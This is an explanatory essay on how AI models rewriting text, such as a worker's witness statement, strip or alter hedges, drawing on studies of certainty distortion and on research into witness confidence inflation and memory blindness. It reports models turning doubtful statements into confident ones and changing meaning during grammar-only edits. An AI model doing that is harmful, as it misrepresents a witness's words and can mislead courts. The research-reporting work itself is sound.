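Larger models distorted fewer sentences in some cases. When rewriting news, Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted 74.8% of sentences, Sonnet 4.6 distorted 66.8%, and Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7%. But all three changed between 27% and 29% of X-ray sentences. Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted 69.5% of the news sentences, only slightly fewer than the smaller Gemini model.

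The full-size GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of news sentences, about as many as gpt-5.4-nano. Unlike nano, it weakened more sentences (about 31%) than it strengthened (15.1%). A draft could therefore make a witness who was sure of something sound doubtful. That is also an error, and it could give the other side a reason to question the testimony.

The model gpt-5.4-mini had the lowest rates, at 39.5% for news and 11.1% for X-ray sentences. It was also the judge, so the researchers worried that its scores might be biased towards its own output. The older software ranked the OpenAI models in the same order, which makes this bias less likely.

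### Whole documents and repeated rewriting

A witness usually asks for a whole statement at once. For longer texts, Belem and colleagues used 500 academic abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim or sentence in the rewrite with its counterpart in the original, then compared how certain the two sounded.

In the abstracts, models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims and strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences and strengthened 1.4% to 3.3%. Llama was again an exception on the reports, where it weakened sentences slightly more often than it strengthened them.

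The large drop for X-ray text probably occurred because half of the single sentences had been uncertain, whereas most sentences in a full report are plain descriptions such as "The right lung is clear", which contain little doubt to remove. A low rate per sentence can therefore hide a much higher rate among the few sentences that contain hedges. The document-level judge has not been fully checked against human readers, and the researchers treat these results as initial evidence. The judge also compares only claims that appear in both texts, so omitting a doubtful claim does not count as certainty distortion.

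Drafts also tend to go through several versions. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, then compared each version with the original sentence. Most of the change in the science sentences happened in the first round, but changes to the X-ray sentences accumulated. Claude Haiku had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share made less certain stayed almost the same. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". A reviewer who compared only the last two versions would not see that the radiologist had originally written "could".

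One possible reason for the difference is that the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the science sentences, 4.84 compared with 1.54, so more hedges could be lost in later rounds. The worker's account is even denser, with four hedges in 28 words, though the researchers counted from their own list of terms. If hedge density does cause the losses to accumulate, a witness who asks an assistant to draft a statement, then make it more formal, then shorten it, risks losing more hedges with each request. The risk may be smaller in a chat because the worker's first message usually remains part of the model's input, whereas each round of the experiment started from the previous version alone.

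### What instructions can fix

The obvious remedy is to tell the assistant to keep the witness's doubts. Belem and colleagues tried similar instructions on the science sentences, adding three one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (invent content), and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting. The first two instructions did not change the models' bias towards making sentences more certain. With the third, models made sentences more certain about as often as less certain.

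Removing the bias is progress for someone studying models in general, but it helps an individual witness less, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a draft makes the worker sound surer about Tom and less sure that he spoke to Dana at all, it contains two errors, even if its average certainty hasn't changed. About 40% of the rewrites were still distorted after the models were explicitly told to avoid this.

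Asking for lighter edits may not solve the problem either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Some prompts asked for a general revision, and others asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. Even the narrow prompts changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, as measured by software that places texts with similar meanings close together.

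A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". When Claude Haiku edited the passage for grammar, it removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. Using AI only for grammar and presentation, as the parties in *Godwin v Godwin* said they did, may therefore still change what a statement means. The essay is only one example, and the study did not measure certainty across the essays. The models had also received an expert's comments on how to improve each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes than a request for proofreading alone.

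The same study found that even minimal edits cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%. Phrases such as "I think" and "as far as I remember" contain a pronoun, so a model that makes a text less personal may remove them too. Asking for a first-person statement might counter this tendency, but "I informed Dana" is in the first person and still expresses no doubt.

Asking a model to be accurate can make it overgeneralize more. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. It measured scope rather than certainty, counting summaries whose conclusions were broader than the original's. A model might, for example, turn a past-tense result about the patients in one trial into a present-tense claim about patients in general. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of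 a broader conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Belem and colleagues did not find that their instruction not to hallucinate backfired in this way, so the effect may depend on the wording, the task or the model.

Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how much randomness enters its choice of words, does not reliably preserve the certainty of the source. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of overly broad conclusions were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. But in Belem and colleagues' science tasks, a temperature of zero distorted certainty more, mostly by increasing it. This setting may therefore keep a summary within the scope of its source but still make it sound too sure.

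Belem and colleagues suggest that a better remedy would be to compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change how certain the source is. A witness can do something similar by hand, checking the draft against the original message one sentence at a time.

A witness's approval of an AI-drafted statement is weak evidence that it preserves what they meant. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to an AI model. Those who relied on it heavily said the result sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote without AI.

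### Why models do it

One possible cause is the confident language common in science journalism, which models may have learned from news articles in their training data. Claude and Gemini began many news rewrites with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered", where the paper had said only that its results provided evidence. This explanation fits the high distortion rates in news rewriting, but it is less convincing as a full explanation because the models also distorted plain paraphrases and human journalists distorted less. When Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to real news sentences about the same findings, it detected a change in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models.

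Witness statements have their own formal conventions, and a model that has learned them may write "Tom was present" because statements usually sound that way. Results from the science and X-ray texts cannot confirm this, but the possibility is a good reason to test models on legal drafting directly.

Shortening the text is another possible cause, because hedges take up words. In a statistical analysis, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, but news rewriting still increased certainty after the researchers controlled for length. Even among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models strengthened about 45% to 55% of news sentences. A model can do this by replacing "suggests" with "shows". Asking an assistant not to shorten the statement would therefore remove at most some of the risk.

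A third explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use after a model has learned from large amounts of text. People compare answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The company then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike hedged answers, the main model will learn to hedge less.

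Evidence from an earlier generation of models supports part of this account. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words that stress certainty 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. People also marked down hedged answers, but had no particular liking for emphatic ones. These preferences favour "Tom was present" over both "I think Tom was present" and "Tom was definitely present". Models trained on preferences of this kind used more certainty-stressing words than hedges, while models without that training used more hedges.

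Training with human feedback doesn't eliminate hedging, however. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) reports that a model used a wider variety of hedges in its wrong answers after this training than before it. Responses to unanswerable questions contained an average of 4.79 hedge words, compared with 1.67 in responses to answerable ones.

Both studies concern models that answer questions, where a hedge reflects how reliable the model's answer is. When a model rewrites the worker's account, the doubt is the worker's, and the model has no information about it beyond his words. A model could hedge its own answers well and still delete someone else's hedges. Belem and colleagues therefore consider training a plausible cause of changed certainty in rewriting, though nobody has yet established this.

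They also tested whether models strengthen claims they would endorse and weaken those they would reject. They asked the models about each scientific claim and compared the answers with the shifts in certainty, but found no meaningful correlation. Genre, compression and training remain possible causes, and may well act together. A model might learn from its training data that formal texts sound confident, and then learn from human feedback that people prefer them that way.

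### What human drafters change

An assistant's errors matter less if a police officer or solicitor would have made the same ones. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared the statements interviewing officers wrote from 15 real witness and victim interviews with transcripts of those interviews. The statements omitted some details, distorted others and included information the interviewee had not mentioned. Every interviewee had signed the statement as an accurate record.

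Fifteen interviews are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory. But it shows that witnesses signed statements that still contained errors in ordinary police work, without any AI. The year and the word "defective" in the forklift draft are the same kind of error as these officers' additions.

Comparisons on scientific text suggest that people preserve the original's meaning better than models do, at least when they know the subject. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for other doctors. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The result varied by model. In a separate test on abstracts, Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

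Neither comparison shows how an assistant's drafting would differ from an officer's or a solicitor's. The medical experts had no stake in the outcome, whereas a lawyer knows which answer would help the client. The journalists whose sentences Belem and colleagues scored worked under different conditions from the models and may have had information from outside the paper. A fair test would give human drafters and models the same recorded interviews and instructions, then compare the certainty of each drafted sentence with the certainty the witness expressed.

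### Ten hedged sentences

Even a modest error rate per sentence can affect most statements. Suppose a witness's account contains ten hedged sentences, and an assistant has a 25% chance of strengthening each one, independently of the others. At least one sentence would become more certain in about 94% of drafts (1 − 0.75^10), and the average draft would contain 2.5 such changes. If the chance were 3% per sentence, at least one would change in about 26% of drafts, and the average would be 0.3 changes.

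The 25% rate comes from the lower end of the results for uncertain X-ray sentences that models rewrote one at a time, and it includes slight shifts in certainty as well as clear ones. The 3% rate is close to the results for Claude (2.8%) and Gemini (3.3%) on complete X-ray reports. It is probably too low for hedged sentences, because it averages over all the sentences in a report, and most of those contain no hedge. Neither rate comes from witness statements, so the true rate for an assistant that drafts one could lie outside this range.

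The assumption that each sentence is changed independently may well be wrong. An assistant that adopts a formal style in the first paragraph will probably keep it to the end, so drafts might tend to lose many hedges or none. In the most extreme case, an assistant that strengthens 25% of sentences overall would strengthen all ten sentences in only a quarter of drafts and none in the rest. The average would still be 2.5 changes per draft.

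If an assistant changes either all the hedges in a draft or none, a checker can detect a bad draft by comparing a single sentence with the witness's own words. If the changes are independent, a checker who compares three of the ten sentences will find an error in only about 58% of drafts at the 25% rate, and has to compare all ten to be sure of catching every draft that has one.

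## How a witness's confidence grows without new information

Comparing a draft with the witness's own words can preserve only the doubt those words express. By the time the worker types "I'm pretty sure Tom was there", he may have told the story to several people and may sound surer than he did when he spoke to Dana. An assistant that copied his message exactly would then copy the extra certainty too.

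### Inflation, better recall and new evidence

Confidence inflation is a rise in a witness's confidence without a gain in accuracy. The baseline is initial confidence, which is how sure the witness was when first asked, before any retelling or reaction to the answer.

Witnesses can also become more confident for good reasons. Suppose the worker was unsure in May which month he had talked with Dana, but was certain by July. He may have found an email dated 11 March in which he told a colleague about the talk. He is then right to be more confident, but his confidence comes from the email, and his memory is no better than before.

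He may also have remembered something new. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are two interviews better than one?*, questioned people twice using the Cognitive Interview, a method designed to help witnesses remember more. The second interview produced new details at little cost to overall accuracy. Other methods of questioning produce much less. In an experiment in *Eyewitness confidence*, Odinot's 2008 doctoral thesis at Leiden University, students who answered the same written questions three times over five weeks added fewer than two correct details each, on average, and none of these first appeared in the third session.

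If the worker has told the story more often but has found no document and remembered nothing new, his added confidence is inflated. He may not be able to tell this from confidence based on new information, because he feels surer either way.

Psychologists can measure confidence inflation only when they know what happened, so they usually film or stage an event. Some then compare each person's later confidence with their earlier confidence. Others compare people's confidence in rehearsed and unrehearsed details at the end of the study. Greater confidence in the rehearsed details does not prove that confidence rose, because people may have stayed equally sure of those details while becoming less sure of the rest.

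### Repeated questions

*Increases in Eyewitness Confidence Resulting From Postevent Questioning*, a short student summary by Beaver, describes three experiments that the psychologist John Shaw published in 1996. People saw slides of a simulated crime scene and answered questions by choosing between fixed options. Further questioning did not make them more accurate, but it raised their confidence in wrong answers in all three experiments and in right answers only in the first.

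In *Repeated postevent questioning can lead to elevated levels of eyewitness confidence* (Shaw and McClure, 1996), 57 students saw someone interrupt their college class, then answered questions about it five times over five weeks. In a second experiment, 79 students answered questions three times over five days. At the last session, students were more confident about items they had already answered questions on than about new items, but they were no more accurate on the repeated items.

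Because accuracy was equal, the students had no good reason to be more confident in the repeated items. The comparison does not show whether their confidence in those items grew or merely declined less than their confidence in the other items.

### Recalling an event in one's own words

Shaw and McClure's students also chose between fixed answers, whereas people giving a statement have to produce their own. Odinot's thesis contains several experiments closer to that situation.

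In one of them, Odinot and a co-author showed 67 students a 21-minute television film that ended in a collision between a car and a motorbike. The students answered 23 open questions in writing and rated their confidence in each detail from 1 to 7. They could say they did not know. One group answered after one, three and five weeks, another after three and five weeks, and a third only after five weeks.

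| Earlier recall sessions | Details correct at five weeks | Average confidence at five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 87% | 6.30 |
| One | 80% | 6.08 |
| None | 71% | 5.50 |

The students who had recalled the film before were more confident at five weeks, but they were also more accurate. Both differences were present when each group first answered. Early questioning seems to have preserved the students' memories, and they were right to feel surer. Within each group, confidence in correct details barely changed between sessions. The researchers concluded that repeated recall had not inflated confidence.

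The figures for errors suggest otherwise. Students in the two-session group repeated 138 errors at the second session, and their average confidence in those errors rose from 4.91 to 5.30. The three-session group repeated 81 errors in all three sessions, and their confidence in these rose only from 5.16 to 5.33, a change small enough to be due to chance.

A later experiment in the thesis did find inflation. Odinot and two colleagues analysed the answers of 62 students who had watched a different film. Twenty-nine practised 15 of 30 open questions after one week and again after three. All 62 students answered all 30 questions after five weeks.

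The students who had practised recalled 22.5 correct details per 15 practised questions, compared with 15.7 for the questions they had not practised. They were also more confident about details on practised questions, both when the details were correct (an average of 5.9, compared with 5.4 on unpractised questions) and when they were wrong (4.9, compared with 4.4).

About 74% of the details the students gave on practised questions were correct, against 70% on the others, which gave them some reason to trust their practised answers a little more. But practice raised their confidence by half a point for right and wrong details alike, so it didn't help them tell which details were right.

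### Why the results conflict

Odinot recounts that two recall studies did not find that repetition made people more confident. Turtle and Yuille (1994) repeatedly tested people's memory of a filmed mock crime, and Ebbesen and Rienick (1998) tested memory of a story 1, 7 and 28 days after it was read aloud. Odinot and colleagues also reported no increase in confidence among another 62 students.

The disagreement may be partly due to the type of test, as the thesis first suggested, since confidence might inflate more when people recognise an answer in a list than when they recall it. Test type cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiment with practised questions used open questions and still found inflation.

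A ceiling effect explains more of the pattern. The students in the collision experiment began with an average confidence above 6 out of 7 in their correct details, so they had almost no room to become surer. They were less confident in their errors, and one group's confidence in those errors rose. If this is right, a witness's average confidence across all answers can stay flat while the witness becomes surer of the mistakes.

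### An experiment with four rehearsals

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, separated right answers from wrong ones and followed the same people over time. Fifty-six Swedish speakers watched a film of two people assaulting a third. An interviewer asked them to describe what they had seen in their own words, then asked open questions about details such as clothing. The interviewer read their answers back, and they rated their confidence in each one from 0% to 100% in steps of 20.

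On four occasions over the next two weeks, half of them wrote down everything they remembered. The other half were not asked to do this. Everyone then returned for an identical interview, and the researchers analysed 5,918 statements from the two sessions. Average confidence was 82.5% both times, so confidence did not rise overall.

The table shows how far average confidence moved between the interviews, in percentage points.

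| | Correct statements | Incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the event down four times | +0.5 | +6.5 |
| No writing task | −1.6 | −0.6 |

Only the rise of 6.5 points was statistically reliable. Researchers often express such a change as *d*, the change divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Here *d* was 0.27 for incorrect statements, conventionally a small effect, and 0.03 for correct ones, almost no effect.

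Gustafsson and colleagues also suspect a ceiling effect. At the first interview, people gave the maximum confidence rating to 61% of their correct statements and 26% of their incorrect ones. On this reading, rehearsal raises confidence in any statement rated below the maximum, correct or not, and incorrect statements gain more because more of them start below it.

They believed they were the first to show confidence inflation only for incorrect memories. Shaw's second and third experiments, as Beaver describes them, had the same pattern more than 20 years earlier, and so did one group in Odinot's collision experiment. This agreement makes the 2022 result easier to trust, because an effect of this size in 56 people would be weak evidence by itself.

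Some of the 6.5 points could come from new errors that people stated confidently, rather than from growing confidence in old ones. The researchers compared all the wrong statements from the first interview with all those from the second, and these were not the same statements. In the free account, people who had rehearsed gave about 12 more correct details than at their first interview and about 5 more incorrect ones. Odinot's 138 repeated errors do not have this problem, since the students rated the same mistakes twice.

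The comparison group had rehearsed too, since everyone went over the film several times at the first interview, in the free account, the direct questions and the confidence ratings. That may have made the writing task's effect look smaller than it would be for a witness nobody had questioned. The participants also watched in comfort, did not talk to other witnesses as part of the study, and waited only two weeks.

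The witnesses also spoke more fluently in the second interview. An index that combined hedges with pauses of more than two seconds fell from 0.57 to 0.45 per statement, and it fell whether or not people had done the writing task. The comparison group did not rate themselves more confident, even though they spoke more fluently. Someone drafting a statement seldom has a numerical confidence rating to go with the witness's words, and so can mistake a firmer-sounding second account for greater confidence.

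### Witnesses to a real robbery

In February 2007, two armed men robbed a supermarket in the Dutch town of Gorinchem. Three months later, Odinot and two colleagues interviewed 14 of the employees and checked their accounts against security camera recordings. The researchers could compare employees who had often thought back to the robbery with those who had done so less. They could not make a similar comparison for talking about it, because all 14 had done so very often.

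The people who often thought back gave their correct details an average confidence rating of 6.31 out of 7 and their incorrect details 6.13. The others' averages were 5.81 and 4.88. People in the first group were almost as sure of their mistakes as of their correct details, but they remembered no more than the others and were no more accurate.

The sample was only fourteen people, and nobody assigned them to think about the robbery more or less often, so it may be that people who feel sure of a memory return to it more. Still, the difference is larger than in the experiments and in the same direction, and these people had real reasons to go over what had happened to them.

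### Briefing and feedback

Other people can also raise a witness's confidence. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which witnesses try to pick out a culprit's face.

Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay staged a theft in front of 80 unsuspecting people (*The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, 1981). The witnesses then looked at a set of photographs that sometimes included the thief. A "prosecutor" briefed half of those who had picked the thief and half of those who had picked an innocent person, suggesting that they rehearse answers to questions they might face in cross-examination. 152 people acting as jurors then watched 38 of the cross-examinations. Briefed witnesses were more confident than those who were not briefed, and the difference was mainly among witnesses who had picked an innocent person.

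Ordinary preparation for hostile questions made the witnesses more confident, even though the prosecutor did not tell them they were right or give them any new facts about the theft. Lawyers have good reasons to prepare witnesses, who may otherwise freeze or misunderstand questions, but this preparation also gives a mistaken witness practice in sounding sure.

Feedback can raise a witness's confidence directly. In an experiment by Wells and Bradfield (1998), people watched a security video of a gunman and then tried to pick him out of a set of photographs. The gunman was not in the set, so all 352 people who made a choice were wrong. The experimenter told some of them "Good, you identified the actual suspect", told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. People who were told they were right later reported having been more certain when they made the choice and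 having had a better view of the gunman. Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014) pooled the experiments that followed and found the same inflation.

Wells and Bradfield asked people how certain they had been at the time. Those who received praise remembered having been sure all along, rather than starting out doubtful and becoming sure. Such a witness cannot correct for the added confidence, because the memory of the original doubt has changed too.

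*Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) reviewed the research on lineups and made the malleability of confidence one of its three main themes. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) put much of the blame for confident false identifications on police and others in the legal system, whose behaviour can leave a witness who first chose hesitantly feeling certain in court.

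It is unclear how far this applies to remembering an event. A witness who picks a face makes a single choice, and an official who seems to know the answer can confirm it in one sentence. An account of a conversation contains many details, and usually no listener knows which are right. The nearest parallel in the forklift case is Tom's presence. If the worker says "I'm pretty sure Tom was there" and his union representative replies "Good, that's what we need", the worker hears approval but learns nothing about whether Tom was there.

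### Ease and commitment

Shaw explained his results by proposing that retrieving an answer makes it come to mind faster the next time, and that witnesses take this speed as a sign that the answer is correct. Psychologists call this the retrieval-fluency hypothesis. It belongs to a broader theory that people cannot inspect the strength of a memory directly and have to infer it from clues such as how much effort it takes to recall.

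Ease of recall is often a good clue to accuracy, since correct memories do tend to come more easily. It fails when something other than accuracy makes an answer come easily. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay (1993), who showed people possible answers to general-knowledge questions before asking the questions. People were faster and more confident when they gave answers they had already seen, whether those answers were right or wrong.

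The 2022 results support this account only in part. Hedges and pauses explained only about 23% of the link between accuracy and confidence. People who did not do the writing task became more fluent but no more confident, which suggests that ease alone does not produce confidence. However, their gain in fluency was small, and counting pauses and hedges may miss much of how easy a memory feels.

Commitment to an earlier answer may also make a witness more confident. A witness who has told a manager, a lawyer or a friend that Tom was there may be reluctant to take it back. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* reports that people who made a confident choice from one lineup tended to make the same choice from a second, whether or not it was correct. But people who picked the same face twice were about as confident the second time as the first. Commitment may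 therefore be a better explanation for why witnesses repeat an error than for why they grow more confident in it.

In Odinot's experiment with practised questions, the students rated their confidence only at the final session, because the researchers did not want them to remember earlier ratings and try to match them. The students still gave practised answers higher ratings. They cannot have been matching an earlier rating, but they could have been trying to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

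Confidence may also depend on the listener. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025) compared people who gave their first account to an interviewer in person with people who gave it to a chatbot. The interviewer group was more confident at first, but its confidence had dropped by a second interview, while the chatbot group's stayed level. The researchers speculate that an interviewer who puts people at ease also makes them feel they are doing well. The second interview did not inflate confidence in either group, which is further evidence that repetition alone has no fixed effect.

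### A story told five times

Suppose the worker told his wife about the brakes on the evening he spoke to Dana. Over the following months he told Tom, a friend, his union representative and an adviser on a helpline. He then asks the assistant for a statement.

The worker was probably sure from the start that he had spoken to Dana, so telling the story five times could add little to his confidence about that. It could add more to his confidence about the month and Tom's presence. The extra confidence does no great harm if Tom was there, but if he wasn't, each telling may have made the mistake a little harder for the worker to doubt. The worker has no way of knowing which happened.

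His confidence probably rose only modestly. If he was 70% sure about Tom on the first evening and gained the 6.5 points that Gustafsson and colleagues measured for wrong statements, he would be about 77% sure when he came to sign. "I'm pretty sure" would still be a fair description. The assistant's draft, "Tom was present", removes the remaining doubt, so it probably adds more certainty than all five tellings did. But the 6.5-point rise is an average from a short experiment, and some witnesses will have changed much more.

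The listeners' reactions could add to the effect. If Tom says he remembers being there, the worker has new evidence and should say where it came from. A nod from his wife only encourages him. The experiments on faces suggest that encouragement can have a powerful effect, but nobody can use them to work out how large it would be for him.

Retelling is also unlikely to have given him an accurate date. After three months of frequent conversation, all 14 supermarket witnesses knew that the robbery happened on a Friday, but only four could give the date. If the worker said "around March" to his wife and says "in March" to the assistant, and has seen no document in between, he has probably dropped the "around" out of habit.

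When a witness in England's Business and Property Courts confirms that he has stated honestly how well he recalls a matter, he may be telling the truth about his present confidence, even if it has grown since his first account. Asking him how sure he was originally may not help, because people who hear approval can misremember their earlier doubt. A text message he sent his wife on the evening of the conversation, saying "told Dana about the brakes, think Tom heard", would be better evidence of how sure he was then than anything he could say now.

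## How a drafted text acts on the memory of the person who signs it

Reading the draft can change the worker's memory as well as record it. The sentence "Tom was present" gives him information he didn't have when he spoke to Dana. Psychologists call anything learned after an event post-event information, and people can mistake it for part of the event. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard demonstration, in which people see a car pass a stop sign, someone tells them it was a yield sign, and many later remember a yield sign.

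In most experiments of this kind, the false detail comes from someone else, but a draft presents it as part of the witness's own account. This might make the witness more likely to spot it, because he knows what he said, or more likely to accept it, because he sees no reason to doubt himself.

### Noticing changes to one's own statement

Police altered 164 witness statements after the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* connects this case with laboratory research on memory blindness.

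*Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) reports three experiments with 101 people, nearly all students. Everyone watched a film of a man assaulting a woman at a bus stop, then typed a statement, saved it and printed it. The experimenter secretly changed up to four details in the file. For example, a bystander's brown hair became red, and the attacker pushed the woman to the ground instead of into the bus stop.

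After a few minutes, two days or about a month, participants read the altered version and answered questions about it. In one question, the researchers told participants they had described the victim as of normal weight and asked for her weight in kilograms. In a final questionnaire, the researchers claimed to have altered only some people's statements and asked participants whether theirs had been altered.

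| Delay before reading | Changes noticed while reading or answering | Noticed only in the questionnaire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 74% | 15% | 89% |
| Two days | 75% | 13% | 88% |
| About a month | 37% | 17% | 54% |

The drop after a month is partly due to a change in the test. For that experiment, the researchers replaced one of the altered details with a subtler one, in which the bystanders walked away with their bicycles instead of riding them. People caught it only 10% of the time. Counting only the three details used in all the experiments, the published percentages work out at about 90%, 84% and 69%. People still noticed less after a month, but the decline was smaller than in the totals.

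The first column of the table is the best guide to what happens when someone signs a draft, because nobody tells a declarant that the text may have been altered. Even those results may be too optimistic, because the interviewer's questions drew attention to each altered detail. The participants had also known these details well, with at least 97% of the details correct in the original statements.

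Sagana and colleagues also describe two studies in which researchers wrote up what people had told them, as a police officer would. Christianson and colleagues (2007) made six changes to each account and asked people to look for mistakes. Those who read the text aloud themselves caught about 72% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it caught 15%. This is worrying for declarants who cannot read, because under English procedure an official reads the affidavit to them. Van Bergen and colleagues (2010) added details as well as changing existing ones, and people caught 55% of the alterations after a day and 27.5% after two weeks.

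The worker will probably read his draft within minutes of typing his account, when people are most likely to notice changes. He might well question "defective" or "2024". But each of Sagana and colleagues' changes replaced one fact with another, whereas removing "I'm pretty sure" leaves "Tom was present", which does not conflict with anything the worker believes. The missing hedge may therefore be harder to notice than a changed fact such as red hair.

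The worker may also overestimate his ability to notice a change. In an experiment described in *This is the person you selected* (2014), people chose the more attractive of two faces, and an experimenter then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. They did not notice most of these switches. When the researchers explained the trick and asked people whether they would have noticed it, the vast majority were confident that they would.

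Some people will sign a statement about something they never saw. The International Chamber of Commerce's report *The Accuracy of Fact Witness Memory in International Arbitration* (2020) describes a study in which researchers falsely accused a student of cheating in a gambling task, then asked the person who had sat next to the student to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. Overall, 20% signed, and those who had watched a doctored video of the cheating were more likely to sign.

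### What happens to the memory afterwards

In *Memory blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) tested whether altered statements changed what people remembered later, which Sagana and colleagues did not test. People saw slides of a crime and reported what they remembered, then saw altered versions of their own reports and took a second memory test. Most missed the alterations, and their memories changed to match them.

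The master's thesis *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes an experiment with this design more fully. Cochran analysed the answers of 165 students who had watched slides in which a thief steals a woman's wallet. The students answered ten questions on 15-point scales. Cochran then showed them their answers but moved three of them by four points, so a student who had put the thief's height at 5 feet 10 might see 6 feet. He told half the students that the answers were their own and the other half that they came from another participant.

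When the students answered again, they changed 61% of the altered answers and 41% of the unaltered ones. Of the changes to altered answers, 81.5% were towards the false version. The average movement was about one point, a quarter of the distance to the false answer. On one measure, the altered answers had less influence when Cochran presented them as the student's own, and on another there was no difference. Calling the text the witness's own account therefore did not make it more persuasive, but it did not prevent the effect either.

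In Cochran and colleagues' second 2016 experiment, people picked a thief from six photographs and later saw a different face presented as their choice. More than half missed the switch. Of those who missed it, 54% changed their choice when they saw the lineup again, compared with 13% of those who noticed. Noticing the switch may protect memory, but people with better memories are also more likely to notice, so the gap probably overstates the protection.

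These experiments cannot show that people lost their original memories. A student who only faintly remembers the thief's height may sensibly trust what looks like her own earlier answer. The distinction makes little difference to a court, because a witness who trusts the record and one whose memory has changed will both sincerely give the same wrong answer.

Cochran and colleagues think an Oregon murder case may be a real example of a written record changing a witness's memory. Sheryl Hilde survived a shooting at a campsite in 2003 and twice failed to pick Samuel Lawson out of a photographic lineup. While she was medicated and unable to speak, police used leading questions to get her to identify him. She later had no memory of that interview, but she came to believe that Lawson was the gunman after reviewing her answers. She testified that she "always knew it was him". Prosecutors dismissed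 the charges in 2014, more than eight years after his conviction. The leading questions could also have influenced her, so the case does not show how much the written record contributed.

### Accounts written for a purpose

A text can affect memory even if nobody has inserted a false detail. In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000), 75 Stanford students read a story about their first week with two new roommates. Each roommate did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral ones. Some students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority, and others wrote to the housing office to complain about one. The rest wrote down everything they could remember about one roommate.

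The letter writers included details that suited their purpose and left out most of the others. They also added an average of about four judgments, such as calling a roommate a slob, compared with 0.4 in the neutral accounts. When everyone tried to recall the original story twenty minutes later, the letter writers remembered more of the details that fitted their letter, according to the summary in the ICC report, and wrongly attributed more such details to the roommate they had written about. Tversky and Marsh found a similar pattern when students wrote a speech urging a jury to convict one of two murder suspects. The students later blamed that suspect for incriminating acts he had not committed in the story.

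The bias comes partly from practice, because writing about only some details strengthens memory for those details. But it also appeared in an experiment where the letters contained hardly any specific details. Tversky and Marsh concluded that writing for a purpose also gives people a general picture of a character, such as "the annoying one", which they later use to fill gaps in their memory.

A statement for a legal dispute also has a purpose. If the worker asks for a statement showing that he warned his employer, the draft will probably emphasize the warning and omit anything that makes it look casual. He might then come to remember the warning as more formal than it was. However, the students wrote their own letters, while the worker only has to read the assistant's draft. This difference could weaken the effect, but these experiments did not test it.

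The bias can last longer than 20 minutes. *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time* (McGregor and Holmes, 1999) found that telling a slanted story about a couple's conflict still influenced people two weeks later when they judged who was to blame. People may also not regard this kind of slant as an error. In *Spinning the stories of our lives* (Marsh and Tversky, 2004), people recorded how they told others about events in their lives. They said that 61% of their retellings contained distortions such as exaggerations or omissions, but called only 42% inaccurate. A witness with the same tolerance could approve a slanted draft in good faith.

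### A contract dispute with assigned roles

The ICC report includes an experiment by the psychologist Kimberley Wade that is closer to a workplace dispute. Her 316 participants were adults from many occupations, and about a quarter worked in legal services. They read about a printing company that had hired a flooring company to lay a tile floor, along with the contract and the transcript of a meeting. Some imagined running the printing company, others imagined running the flooring company, and a control group had no role.

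About two days later, participants learned that the tiles had cracked under machines that the printers rolled around the factory. They had to answer questions as witnesses, as honestly as they could. One question was whether the flooring company's representative could have seen the machines moving when he visited. The correct answer was no, because the visitors had bypassed the factory floor.

Before the test, some participants read a memo from their own company's lawyer. The printing company's memo stated, falsely, that the flooring staff could see the machines moving. The flooring company's memo stated, correctly, that its staff had not seen this.

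| Imagined role and memo | "No" (correct) | "Yes" (wrong) | "I do not remember" | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
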